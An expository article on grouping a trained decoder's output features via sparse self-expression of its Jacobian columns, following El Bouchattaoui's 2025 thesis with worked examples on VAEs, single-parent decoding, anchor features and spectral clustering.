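# Finding groups of features in a trained neural network from its Jacobian

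## Latent variables, outputs and the Jacobian that links them

Many neural networks compute a large number of outputs from a few internal quantities called latent variables. The Jacobian of such a network is a table of derivatives with a row for each latent variable and a column for each output. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that latent variable changes and the others stay fixed. Outputs that depend on the same latent variables have nonzero entries in the same rows, so the Jacobian offers a way to group thousands of outputs by the latent variables they depend on.

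The doctoral thesis *Apprentissage de la causalité pour les données longitudinales* (*Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data*; El Bouchattaoui, 2025) gives the fullest account of one method for finding groups of features from the Jacobian, with retail purchases as its guiding example. A builders' merchant sells thousands of products, and a customer's purchases in one week can be recorded as a list of counts, one per product. A model may explain the whole list with a few unmeasured quantities, called latent variables, such as how much roofing work and how much bathroom work the customer has under way. When the roofing work increases, so do purchases of tiles, battens and roofing nails. The model never receives a label that groups these three products, but if it has learned anything about roofing, the grouping should appear in how its outputs respond to its latent variables.

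### The decoder and its latent variables

A latent variable is a variable in the model that does not appear in the data. The decoder $f$ is the part of the network that maps the latent variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_{d_z})$ to the outputs. An output feature is one coordinate $f_j$ of the decoder's output, such as the predicted purchases of product $j$. The number of outputs $d_x$ is usually far larger than the number of latent variables $d_z$.

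The most familiar network of this kind is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of two networks trained together. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) describes an encoder that infers latent values for an observed data point and a decoder that turns latent values into a distribution over possible observations. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, give a simple example for data made of zeros and ones. The model draws the latent variables from a standard normal distribution and feeds them to the decoder, which returns a probability $p_j$ for each coordinate $j$. The model then sets coordinate $j$ to one with probability $p_j$. The decoder's output here is the list of probabilities, and the data point is a random draw from them. Similarly, in the retail case, $f_j(z)$ is the expected number of purchases of product $j$, and a real customer's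 count scatters around it. Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, write the general model as $x = f(z) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the scatter and only $f$ enters the Jacobian.

Training a VAE means maximising a quantity called the evidence lower bound. For one data point $x$ it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] \;-\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

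where $q(z\mid x)$ is the encoder's distribution over latent values and $p(z)$ is the distribution that the model assumes for the latents before it has any data. The first term is high when the decoder assigns high probability to the data point that went in. The second term is a penalty that grows as the encoder's distribution moves away from $p(z)$. Neither term places any direct restriction on which latents a given output may depend on. An ordinary VAE can therefore fit its data well while every product responds a little to every latent variable, and then there are no clean groups to find.

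Statisticians have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem. In linear factor analysis, the model is $x = Bz + \varepsilon$, where the loadings matrix $B$ gives the change in each output per unit change in each latent variable. Moran and Aragam take the $k$th group to be the features with nonzero entries in column $k$ of $B$. *Generative Modeling* (2025) describes the VAE as nonlinear factor analysis, with the decoder as the nonlinear analogue of the loadings. In a nonlinear decoder, the effect of a latent variable on an output can vary from one latent point to the next, so the Jacobian at each point takes the place of a single matrix $B$.

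### Gradients and the Jacobian

The partial derivative of an output with respect to one latent variable, $\partial f_j/\partial z_k$, is the rate at which $f_j$ changes as $z_k$ changes and the other latents stay fixed. The gradient of an output, $\nabla_z f_j$, is the vector of its $d_z$ partial derivatives, one for each latent.

Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, work with a function of two variables that shows the idea well enough:

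$$y = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2 .$$

At the point $(2, 5)$, the logarithm contributes $1/2$ to the derivative with respect to $x_1$, the product contributes $5$ and the sine contributes nothing, for a total of $5.5$. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is $2 - \cos 5$, or about $1.72$, so the gradient is roughly $(5.5, 1.72)$. At $(1, 5)$, the gradient of the same function is roughly $(6, 0.72)$, because the gradient depends on the point at which it is evaluated.

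A decoder with $d_x$ outputs has $d_x$ gradients. Put them side by side as columns and the result is the Jacobian:

$$J = \big[\nabla_z f_1,\ \nabla_z f_2,\ \dots,\ \nabla_z f_{d_x}\big], \qquad J_{kj} = \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial z_k}.$$

The Jacobian has one row per latent variable and one column per output feature. With ten latent variables and 5,000 products as the output features, it is a 10 by 5,000 table, and each column is the gradient of one product's output with respect to the latent variables.

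From here on, the Jacobian has one column per output. Much of the literature uses the opposite orientation; Baydin and colleagues, for example, give each output a row. El Bouchattaoui states in the chapter on this method that gradients are the columns, and every formula there depends on it, although the thesis's table of notation lists the transposed shape.

Computing the Jacobian is routine. A crude method is to change one latent variable by a small amount, run the decoder again and divide the change in each output by the change in the latent. The result is only approximate, because a large step introduces error from the function's curvature and a very small one magnifies rounding error. Automatic differentiation avoids both problems. It breaks the decoder into elementary operations with known derivatives, such as addition, multiplication and exponentials, and applies the chain rule to each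 as the program runs. At a chosen latent point where the decoder is differentiable, this gives the Jacobian exactly, up to machine precision. In what Baydin and colleagues call forward mode, one pass through the program yields the derivatives of all outputs with respect to one latent, which is one row of $J$. With ten latents, the full Jacobian therefore takes ten passes, whether there are fifty products or 5,000.

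Evaluating the Jacobian at a point gives a table of numbers for that point rather than a formula. An entry can be zero there even if the output depends on the corresponding variable. For example, the output $z_1^2$ depends on $z_1$, but its derivative is zero at $z_1 = 0$.

### Six outputs from four latents

A small decoder makes the pattern visible. It has four latent variables and six outputs:

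$$f(z) = \big(z_1,\; z_2,\; z_1+z_2,\; z_3,\; z_4,\; z_3-z_4\big).$$

In the retail picture, $z_1$ could be roofing work and $z_2$ bathroom work. Output 1 is then a product for roofs, output 2 a product for bathrooms, and output 3 something like sealant that customers use for both. Output 6 is a product that customers buy more of as $z_3$ rises and less of as $z_4$ rises. The Jacobian is:

| | $f_1 = z_1$ | $f_2 = z_2$ | $f_3 = z_1+z_2$ | $f_4 = z_3$ | $f_5 = z_4$ | $f_6 = z_3-z_4$ |
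|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $z_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $z_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $z_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The Jacobian's nonzero entries are all in two blocks, one at the top left and one at the bottom right. Raising $z_1$ by 0.1 raises outputs 1 and 3 by 0.1 and leaves the other four unchanged. Changing $z_1$ or $z_2$ does not affect outputs 4, 5 or 6.

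Each gradient is a vector in a four-dimensional space, but the gradients in each block lie in a single plane. Those of outputs 1, 2 and 3 lie in the plane of the $z_1$ and $z_2$ directions, and those of outputs 4, 5 and 6 lie in the plane of $z_3$ and $z_4$. Any two of the three gradients in a block span its plane, so the third is a combination of them. The gradient of output 3 is the gradient of output 1 plus that of output 2, and the gradient of output 6 is that of output 4 minus that of output 5. Gradients from the other plane don't help to rebuild any of these vectors. The method relies on this property, because sparse self-expression, which rebuilds each gradient from as few of the others as possible, should then draw on gradients from the same block.

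The example is simplified in three ways. Its decoder is linear, so the table is the same at every latent point. Its zeros are exact, whereas a trained network would more likely have small numbers there. Its columns are ordered so that the blocks are visible. Shuffling them would hide the blocks without changing any dependence, and the blocks are usually hidden like this when there are thousands of products in, say, stock-number order. Even in this example, outputs 1 and 2 share no latent variable and are linked only through output 3, so whether the three form one group or two overlapping ones depends on how a group is defined.

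### Responding together and correlating

For a Jacobian, two outputs "move together" when they respond to the same latent variables. This is easy to confuse with correlation in the data, but either can occur without the other.

For a linear decoder, leaving out the noise, the covariance matrix of the outputs is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(x) = J^{\top}\, \Sigma\, J,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the latents. The Jacobian is only one ingredient. Suppose first that the four latents are uncorrelated and each has variance one. Outputs 1 and 3, which share $z_1$, then have a correlation of about 0.71, and no output in the first block correlates with any output in the second. So far the correlations respect the blocks.

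Now suppose $z_1$ and $z_3$ have a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else changes. The Jacobian stays the same, but outputs 1 and 4, which share no latent variable, now have a correlation of 0.8. This is higher than the 0.71 between outputs 1 and 3, which do share one, so grouping the outputs by correlation would put 1 and 4 together before 1 and 3.

Conversely, two outputs can depend on the same latent variable and still be uncorrelated. If $z_1$ has a variance of 1, $z_2$ has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1 (a correlation of −0.5), then the covariance of outputs 1 and 3 is $1 - 1 = 0$, even though both outputs rise one for one with $z_1$.

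Latent variables are often correlated. A large building firm tends to have more roofing work and more bathroom work than a small one, so firms that buy more tiles also tend to buy more taps, even if no single project needs both. Moran and Aragam point out that correlated factors arise naturally when the latent variables are causally related, and in the retail models El Bouchattaoui considers, the latents influence one another over time.

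A Jacobian entry measures only the direct effect of a latent on an output, because a partial derivative holds the other latents fixed. It leaves out any effect the latents have on each other. For example, if roofing work brings in bathroom work a month later, more roofing work will eventually increase tap sales, but the derivative of tap sales with respect to the roofing latent can still be zero.

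### Where the method comes from

The method belongs to causal representation learning. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines this field as the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations. For example, a model might recover an object's position from pixels, or a customer's current projects from counts of individual products. Much of the field's theory is about when a model can recover the right latent variables and the causal arrows between them. The arrows from the latents to the observed variables have had less attention. In their review, Moran and Aragam split the full causal graph into these two parts and say the latent-to-observed part is not their main focus, though they note that it could help in interpreting the latents. If a set of genes with a known function all load on one factor, for instance, that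 function can serve as the factor's interpretation.

El Bouchattaoui's thesis, defended at Université Paris-Saclay in November 2025, starts from this gap. It grew out of work with Saint-Gobain, a building-materials company whose chief data and analytics officer was one of the supervisors. The customers are craftsmen and construction firms, and each coordinate of the data counts purchases of one product in one period. An analyst who fits a causal model to such data gets a few latent variables with arrows between them, but may have no idea what any of the variables represents. El Bouchattaoui calls this the "so what?" question. The proposed answer, which began as a 2024 workshop paper, keeps the causal model unchanged and adds a penalty on the decoder's Jacobian during training, so that the products fall into groups. An analyst can then compare the groups with product categories that the model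 was never given.

Earlier work tried to make decoders easier to interpret by imposing stricter rules. Single-parent decoding allows each output to depend on only one latent variable. The anchor-feature assumption requires every latent to have some outputs that depend on it alone, typically at least two. The six-output decoder breaks both rules, since outputs 3 and 6 each depend on two latents and each latent has only one output to itself. Its two blocks are still easy to see, which is a good reason to want a looser condition.

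A looser condition still has to be shown to be useful, and the six-output decoder is too simple to show much. What should count as a group when outputs share some of their latents or connect only through a chain? Must one set of coefficients rebuild the gradients at every latent point, or only at the points where they were computed? Under what assumptions can one prove that the groups are right, and do trained decoders satisfy them? How much computation does the penalty need with thousands of outputs, and does it find better groups in experiments than simpler ways of sorting the same Jacobian? Quite different latent variables can sometimes fit the same data equally well, so it is not obvious how much one can learn from a group of outputs about the inside of the network, let alone about the customers.

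## What counts as a group of features

El Bouchattaoui's thesis gives two definitions of a group, one that yields disjoint groups and one that yields overlapping ones. Both start from a graph showing which outputs depend on which latents.

### The graph from latents to outputs

The graph has the latent variables in one layer and the output features in the other. An arrow runs from latent $z_k$ to output $f_j$ if the partial derivative $\partial f_j/\partial z_k$ is nonzero for at least some latent values. A Jacobian computed at a single point can miss an arrow because the derivative may be zero there, as it is for $z_1^2$ at $z_1=0$. The latents with arrows into an output are its latent parents.

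An arrow shows that a dependence exists but not how large it is. If more roofing work raises sales by a hundred tiles and a thousandth of a tap, tiles and taps each get one arrow. Derivatives in a trained network are rarely exactly zero, so applying the definition literally would connect almost every latent to every output. An analyst therefore has to choose a cut-off below which a derivative counts as zero.

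### Shared-parent groups and overlapping groups

The shared-parent rule puts two outputs in the same group if they have a latent parent in common or if a chain of such pairs connects them. Sharing a parent is not transitive. In the six-output decoder, $z_1$ shares a parent with $z_1+z_2$, which shares one with $z_2$, but $z_1$ and $z_2$ share none. Including the chains gives the transitive closure of the relation, so the groups are disjoint.

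The overlapping rule makes one group per latent variable, containing every output that depends on that variable. An output that depends on three latent variables therefore belongs to three groups.

El Bouchattaoui illustrates both rules with a graph of five latents and twelve outputs:

| Latent | Outputs that depend on it |
|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 1, 2, 3 |
| $z_2$ | 3, 4, 5 |
| $z_3$ | 5, 6 |
| $z_4$ | 7, 8, 9 |
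| $z_5$ | 9, 10, 11, 12 |

Each row of the table is one overlapping group, so there are five. The shared-parent groups are larger. Output 1 shares $z_1$ with outputs 2 and 3, so all three are in the same group. Output 3 also depends on $z_2$, which adds outputs 4 and 5, and output 5 depends on $z_3$, which adds output 6. The group ends there because none of these six outputs shares a latent with any other output. Outputs 7 to 12 form a second group, connected through output 9. Outputs 1 and 6 are in the same group although they have no latent in common.

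Merging any of the five overlapping groups that share a member gives the two shared-parent groups, but the original five cannot be recovered from those two. The overlapping groups, labelled by latent, specify the whole graph.

El Bouchattaoui says that clustering "is not unique" and allows a rule to start from any symmetric test on the parents of two outputs. The thesis is not entirely consistent about which rule it uses. At one point it describes a group as the outputs whose gradients have the same support, that is, exactly the same latent parents. Taken literally, this would split the twelve outputs into eight groups: 1 and 2 together, 7 and 8 together, 10 to 12 together, and each of the other five alone.

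The method compares the columns of the Jacobian, so it groups outputs. An analyst then identifies each group of latents as the set that feeds one block of outputs. In the example, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ feed outputs 1 to 6, while $z_4$ and $z_5$ feed the rest. Under the shared-parent rule, the groups of latents are disjoint, because all the outputs that depend on a given latent are in the same block.

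### An output that bridges two blocks

The difference between the two rules is clearest when one output connects two blocks. Suppose the six-output decoder gains a seventh output, $z_2+z_3$. It might be work gloves, which customers buy for bathroom jobs and for whatever kind of work $z_3$ represents.

| Rule | Groups with six outputs | Groups after adding $z_2+z_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-parent | $\{z_1,\ z_2,\ z_1+z_2\}$, $\{z_3,\ z_4,\ z_3-z_4\}$ | All seven outputs in one group |
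| Overlapping | $\{z_1,\ z_1+z_2\}$, $\{z_2,\ z_1+z_2\}$, $\{z_3,\ z_3-z_4\}$, $\{z_4,\ z_3-z_4\}$ | $\{z_1,\ z_1+z_2\}$, $\{z_2,\ z_1+z_2,\ z_2+z_3\}$, $\{z_3,\ z_3-z_4,\ z_2+z_3\}$, $\{z_4,\ z_3-z_4\}$ |

The first six columns of the Jacobian are the same as before, but the shared-parent rule no longer finds any structure in them. The overlapping rule only adds the gloves to two of its four groups. In general, one new arrow adds one member to one overlapping group, but it can merge two shared-parent groups of any size. In a catalogue of 5,000 products, one product that customers buy for every kind of work would make the shared-parent rule put the whole catalogue in one group.

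This seems to favour the overlapping rule, but the groups that rule gives depend on which latents the model uses. For example, we can replace $z_1$ and $z_2$ in the first block of the decoder with $u = z_1+z_2$ and $w = z_2$. The three outputs keep the same values, but are now written as $u-w$, $w$ and $u$. The overlapping groups were outputs 1 and 3 (for $z_1$) and outputs 2 and 3 (for $z_2$). Now they are outputs 1 and 3 (for $u$) and outputs 1 and 2 (for $w$). If the model is free to choose how its latents are distributed, both versions fit the data equally well.

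This particular change leaves the shared-parent group intact. More generally, mixing latents within a block can never join that block to another, but it can split the block. For example, the outputs $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$ share both their parents, $z_1$ and $z_2$, but share none if the model uses the sum and the difference as its latents.

Latents are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions fix them, rather than leaving several equally good versions. Single-parent decoding and anchor features, the two stricter assumptions that El Bouchattaoui wants to relax, are meant largely to make the latents identifiable.

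### Single-parent decoding

If no output has more than one latent parent, the overlapping groups share no members and are the same as the shared-parent groups, so either rule works. *Causal Representation Learning in Temporal Data via Single-Parent Decoding* (Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption for climate data, where each output is a measurement at one place on Earth and each latent represents a region.

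They enforce it with a matrix $W$ that has a row for each output and a column for each latent. A positive entry means an arrow from that latent to that output. Training keeps every entry at zero or above and pushes the columns towards being orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and any two have a dot product of zero. The dot product of two columns is a sum of non-negative terms, one per output, so it is zero only if every term is zero. No output can then have a positive entry in both columns. Each row of $W$ therefore acts as a mask that lets at most one latent through to the network that computes that output.

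In return, the latents become identifiable. Brouillard and colleagues prove that if two single-parent models produce the same distribution of data, and both decoders are smooth with smooth inverses, then each latent in one model is a function of a single latent in the other. Intuitively, each output depends on one latent in each model, so wherever the output responds, the value of one latent determines the value of the other. The two models therefore give the same groups, though they may number their latents differently or measure them on different scales. If the latents affect one another only with a time lag, the data also determine the causal graph between them.

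Brouillard and colleagues' method sorted 6,250 grid cells into 50 groups using 75 years of weekly sea-level pressure data. Every group was a connected region, although the constraint does not require that, and the regions broadly match those the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew by hand. Without the constraint, the learned regions were scattered and harder to interpret.

However, the theorem only compares models that match the data distribution exactly, so it doesn't guarantee that training will settle on one answer. *Towards Causal Representations of Climate Model Data* (Boussard, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to climate simulation data. For temperature and precipitation, the groups resembled known climate patterns. For methane emissions, the groups differed greatly between training steps at which the loss was almost the same. The paper suggests that emissions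 are harder because they depend on policy and economic activity rather than on natural processes. Purchases at a builders' merchant may be hard for the same reason.

The more basic objection to assuming that each output has one parent is that many have several. Sealant, for example, is used for both roofs and bathrooms. *Discovering Latent Causal Graphs from Spatiotemporal Data* (Wang, Varambally and colleagues, 2024) calls the assumption "overly restrictive" for climate data, since atmospheric patterns and ocean currents can jointly drive the weather at one location. The paper instead gives each latent a smooth bump of influence on the map and lets the bumps overlap. It proves that the latents are still identifiable, up to order and scale, if there are measurements at every point of a continuous map.

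Brouillard and colleagues acknowledge that real data may violate their assumption, but they did not test what happens then. Wang and colleagues partly did, because their synthetic data come from overlapping bumps. The single-parent method was only slightly worse than theirs at recovering the causal graph when the latents influenced one another linearly, but much worse when they did so nonlinearly. However, these data favour Wang and colleagues' method because they follow its model. That method would also be hard to apply to retail data, because products have no positions on a map. The bumps never quite reach zero, so by the derivative definition every latent is a parent of every location, and getting groups requires choosing a cut-off.

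Hickman, Trajkovic and colleagues (2025) nonetheless keep the assumption in *Causal Climate Emulation with Bayesian Filtering*, and consider it necessary for recovering causal structure in their framework. They call it the main limitation of their model, because it divides the map into separate pieces and may require many latents to represent complex patterns. Dropping the orthogonality constraint did not obviously improve their predictions. The standard deviation of global mean temperature was 0.18 in the simulation they were imitating, 0.28 in their full model and 0.53 without the constraint.

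A more recent climate model, in *Learning Hierarchical Causal Representations of the Effects of Forcings on Temperature* (2026), adds one global latent above 48 regional ones. Greenhouse gases can then affect every location through the global latent, while each location still has only one direct parent. The published version of Brouillard and colleagues' paper has a new title, *Learning a Spatial Partitioning and its Causal Relations from Temporal Data* (2026), and presents the task as partitioning the observed variables. Single-parent decoding does seem to fit problems in which the researcher wants a partition.

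### Anchor features

The anchor-feature assumption is looser because it restricts only the anchors, which are outputs that depend on a single latent. The other outputs can depend on any number of latents. *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding* (Moran, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) requires each latent to have at least two anchors that depend on it through the same function. Nobody needs to know in advance which outputs are the anchors.

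The three outputs $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_1+z_2$ show why one anchor per latent is not enough. With the original latents, output 1 is an anchor for $z_1$ and output 2 is an anchor for $z_2$. With $u$ and $w$, output 3 is an anchor for $u$ and output 2 is an anchor for $w$. Both pairs satisfy the assumption, so it can't be used to tell which pair is correct. If we add a second copy of outputs 1 and 2, the original latents have two anchors each, but $u$ still has only one, because both copies of output 1 are the mixture $u-w$. Requiring two anchors per latent therefore rules out $u$ and $w$.

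El Bouchattaoui uses the twelve-output graph to illustrate anchor features, but the graph does not meet this standard because $z_2$ and $z_3$ have only one anchor each, outputs 4 and 6 respectively.

Moran and colleagues prove identifiability in two steps. First, if the anchors are known, the data determine each latent up to an invertible, possibly nonlinear, change of scale. Second, with unlimited data, the anchors can be identified from the covariance matrix of the outputs, because two anchors for the same latent covary more strongly with each other than with any non-anchor. This second step needs further conditions, including that each latent's variance exceeds its covariance with any other latent. Their example is a set of news articles in which every piece about sport also discusses politics. Words about sport would then be as correlated with words about politics as with each other,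 so the two topics could not be separated using the data.

The sparse VAE gives each output $j$ a mask $w_j$ with one weight per latent, and multiplies the latents by these weights before the decoder computes the output. If the weight $w_{jk}$ is zero, latent $k$ cannot affect output $j$. A prior distribution called the Spike-and-Slab Lasso pushes most weights close to zero while letting a few be large. For each latent, the outputs with large weights form a group, and these groups can overlap.

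In one test, Moran and colleagues generated 1,000 data points from two latents with a correlation of 0.6. The seven outputs had the means

$$\big(z_1,\ 2z_1,\ 3z_1^2,\ 4z_2,\ 5z_2,\ 6\sin z_2,\ 7z_1z_2\big).$$

The sparse VAE started with five latents, set the weights of three to zero and recovered the true pattern of dependence. An ordinary VAE recovered $z_2$ fairly well but not $z_1$. The example doesn't satisfy the assumption, since $z_1$ and $2z_1$ are not the same function, so the method can apparently tolerate some departure from the theory. But across a range of such datasets, recovery declined once the correlation between the latents exceeded about 0.4. This matters for retail data, where large firms tend to have more of every kind of work. On ratings of 300 films, the groups were easy to recognise. For example, the four films with the largest weights for one latent were *A Bug's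 Life*, *Monsters, Inc.* and two *Toy Story* films.

The prior encourages sparse masks but doesn't require any latent to have two anchors. El Bouchattaoui objects that it is therefore unclear whether training enforces the assumption behind the theorem. Moran and colleagues chose the prior because searching the covariance matrix for anchors would require laborious tuning, and they offer no guarantee that training finds the right solution. The masks also slow training because each output needs its own pass through the decoder at every step, so 5,000 products would require 5,000 passes.

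El Bouchattaoui cites work by Freyaldenhoven and colleagues in which statistical tests often reject the anchor assumption for real collections of text. Measurement noise or routine preprocessing can spoil an anchor. Suppose an analyst divides each product's count by the customer's total purchases to compare large firms with small ones. When bathroom work increases, the total goes up and the share of roof tiles goes down, even if the customer buys as many tiles as before. The share of tiles now also depends on the bathroom latent, and the same happens to every other product, so no anchors are left.

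El Bouchattaoui's own condition lets every output have several parents and requires no anchors. The two stricter assumptions are meant to identify the individual latents, but El Bouchattaoui leaves that to whatever causal model the penalty is added to. Any overlapping groups are therefore only as meaningful as the latents that model provides.

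## How sparse self-expression turns gradients into groups

El Bouchattaoui's condition comes from sparse subspace clustering, which Elhamifar and Vidal introduced in computer vision in *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2009). They used it to separate the moving objects in 167 video sequences. El Bouchattaoui applies it to the columns of a decoder's Jacobian to sort outputs instead of points in a video.

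### Points in a union of subspaces

Suppose a camera films two cars while software tracks a few hundred points on them for 30 frames. Each point has two coordinates per frame, so its path is a vector with 60 entries. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in a longer paper also called *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, use the fact that, under a simplified camera model, the paths of all points on one rigid object lie in a subspace of at most four dimensions. The vectors from the two cars therefore lie in a union of two small subspaces, and the task is to assign each vector to its subspace. Methods such as k-means, which assign each vector to the nearest of several centres, don't suit this problem because vectors in the same subspace can be far apart.

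Self-expression gets around this by writing each vector as a combination of the others. If the vectors are the columns of a matrix $Y$, then for each vector $y_i$ we look for weights $c_i$ such that

$$y_i = Y c_i, \qquad c_{ii} = 0.$$

Without the condition $c_{ii}=0$, we could write every vector as one times itself. The coefficient matrix $C$ would then be the identity, which contains no information about groups.

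In a subspace of dimension $d$, any $d$ other vectors in general position are enough to rebuild a given one. There are usually many more vectors than that, so the equation has infinitely many solutions, and some of them mix in vectors from the wrong subspace. The gradients of the six-output decoder, written $g_1$ to $g_6$, show how this happens. We know that $g_1 = g_3 - g_2$. But $g_4 - g_5 - g_6 = 0$, so we can add any multiple of that expression:

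$$g_1 = g_3 - g_2 + t\,(g_4 - g_5 - g_6).$$

This holds for every number $t$, but only $t=0$ stays within the first block. That solution has two nonzero weights, while all the others have five.

The obvious rule is therefore to choose the solution with the fewest nonzero weights. Finding it is NP-hard in general, so no efficient algorithm is known for large problems. Elhamifar and Vidal instead minimise the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of the weights:

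$$\min \|c_i\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i = Yc_i,\ c_{ii}=0.$$

The $\ell_1$ norm is the closest convex substitute for the count of nonzeros. Convexity means that any local minimum is also a global one, so standard solvers can find it. In the example, the $\ell_1$ norm is $2+3|t|$, which is smallest at the sparsest solution, $t=0$. Minimising the largest absolute weight would not single out this solution, because that weight equals 1 for every $t$ between $-1$ and $1$. Minimising the sum of squares, $2+3t^2$, also gives $t=0$ here, but it generally favours many small weights over a few large ones.

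Real vectors are noisy and don't lie exactly in a subspace. The usual remedy is to allow some error in the rebuilding and penalise it:

$$\min_C\ \|C\|_1 + \lambda\,\|Y - YC\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{diag}(C)=0,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. Statisticians call a least-squares fit with an $\ell_1$ penalty a lasso. The problem splits into a separate lasso for each column of $C$.

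On 155 videos, Elhamifar and Vidal's method, sparse subspace clustering, assigned an average of 2.18% of the points to the wrong object, compared with 2.56% to 5.41% for five alternatives. On the videos with three moving objects, however, its average error was 4.40%, compared with 4.03% for the best alternative.

### From gradients to groups

To group outputs, El Bouchattaoui replaces the data matrix $Y$ with the Jacobian $J$. Each output is now a point in a space with one dimension per latent variable, and the condition becomes $J = JC$, where $C$ has a zero diagonal. In the thesis, El Bouchattaoui looks for one $C$ that works at all latent values, but a single latent point is enough to show the steps.

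**Collect and normalise the gradients.** El Bouchattaoui assumes that every gradient has length one. Otherwise, the groups could depend on the units of the outputs. If the decoder's sealant output were in single tubes instead of boxes of a hundred, its gradient would be a hundred times longer, and a weight of 0.01 on it would do what a weight of 1 did before. The $\ell_1$ penalty for using sealant would then be smaller only because the units had changed. Normalising also stops the decoder from reducing the squared error during training just by shrinking its gradients. However, an output whose gradient is zero at the chosen point has no direction to normalise, and if the gradient is nearly zero, normalising magnifies its noise. Gradient clipping, which El Bouchattaoui mentions as a common way to normalise, usually caps the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's weights,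 which doesn't give the output gradients length one.

The six-output example is easier to follow without normalisation, so the numbers below use the original gradients.

**Solve one $\ell_1$ problem per output.** The solutions for the six outputs are:

$$\begin{aligned} g_1 &= g_3 - g_2, & g_2 &= g_3 - g_1, & g_3 &= g_1 + g_2,\\ g_4 &= g_5 + g_6, & g_5 &= g_4 - g_6, & g_6 &= g_4 - g_5. \end{aligned}$$

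Each equation gives one column of $C$. For example, the first column has $-1$ in row 2, $1$ in row 3 and zeros elsewhere. With 5,000 products there are 5,000 such problems, each with 4,999 unknown weights. Elhamifar and Vidal found that general-purpose interior-point solvers tend to leave many small nonzero weights, which makes the later clustering worse.

An exact solution exists only if every gradient is a linear combination of the others. If only one product responds to some latent variable, its gradient can't be written this way. The lasso version leaves the part of that gradient along the latent variable as error, and if the product responds to no other latent variable, it gets no links.

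**Build the affinity matrix.** The weights can be negative, and output $j$ may help to rebuild output $k$ without the reverse being true. To get a single link strength for each pair, El Bouchattaoui averages the absolute weights in the two directions:

$$A = \tfrac12\big(|C| + |C|^{\top}\big).$$

In the example, all the nonzero weights are $1$ or $-1$, so every pair of outputs within a block has an affinity of 1 and every pair from different blocks has an affinity of 0. Outputs 1 and 3 share a latent variable and outputs 1 and 2 don't, but both pairs have the same affinity.

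**Form the graph Laplacian.** The affinity matrix defines a graph with outputs as nodes and affinities as link strengths. In the example, the graph is two separate triangles. The degree of an output is the sum of its affinities, and the Laplacian is $L = D - A$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees. Each output here has degree 2, so each block of the Laplacian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

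The Laplacian is useful because of an identity that holds for any assignment of numbers $v_1,\dots,v_{d_x}$ to the outputs:

$$v^{\top} L v = \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2.$$

This sum is zero only if $v$ assigns equal numbers to linked outputs, so $v$ must be constant on each connected piece of the graph. The number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ therefore equals the number of connected pieces. If weak links join two pieces, one of the zero eigenvalues becomes a small positive number.

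The eigengap rule chooses the number of groups. It sorts the eigenvalues from smallest to largest and counts how many come before the largest jump. In the example, the eigenvalues are $0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3$. The largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, so the rule gives two groups.

*A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) says that this rule works well when the clusters are very pronounced but gives ambiguous answers when they are noisy or overlap. Estimates from the eigenvalues are often unreliable when there is noise, so Elhamifar and Vidal gave every algorithm the correct number of groups in their experiments with real data, but an analyst with an unlabelled catalogue of products doesn't have that number.

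The final step, **spectral clustering**, puts the eigenvectors for the Laplacian's smallest eigenvalues, one per group, in the columns of a matrix. Row $j$ gives coordinates for output $j$, and k-means clusters the rows. In the example, the eigenvectors for the two zero eigenvalues can be $(1,1,1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,1,1,1)$. Outputs 1 to 3 then all have the coordinates $(1,0)$ and outputs 4 to 6 all have $(0,1)$, so k-means easily separates them. Elhamifar and Vidal use a version of the Laplacian that corrects for differences in degree, while El Bouchattaoui uses the plain one. Both versions give the same groups in this example.

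Normalising the gradients changes the numbers only a little. Output 3's gradient becomes $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt2$, and its affinity with outputs 1 and 2 rises to about 1.06. The nonzero eigenvalues become 3.06 and 3.18, each appearing twice. The largest jump still comes after the second eigenvalue.

### Bridges and overlapping groups

The two blocks in this example have no links between them. Adding the seventh output, $z_2+z_3$ (the work gloves), connects them because its gradient is $g_7 = g_2 + g_4$. If the other six solutions stay the same, the gloves have an affinity of 0.5 with each of outputs 2 and 4, and the eigenvalues are roughly $0,\ 0.15,\ 1,\ 3,\ 3,\ 3.35,\ 3.5$. The largest jump now comes after the third eigenvalue, so spectral clustering returns three groups, the two original blocks and the gloves alone.

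The shared-parent rule, by contrast, puts all seven outputs in one group. The result from spectral clustering is probably more useful to an analyst, but it is less certain than it looks because the solution is no longer unique. The gradient $g_2$ equals both $g_3 - g_1$ and $g_7 - g_4$, and the coefficients in both have an $\ell_1$ norm of 2, so the affinities depend on which solution the solver returns.

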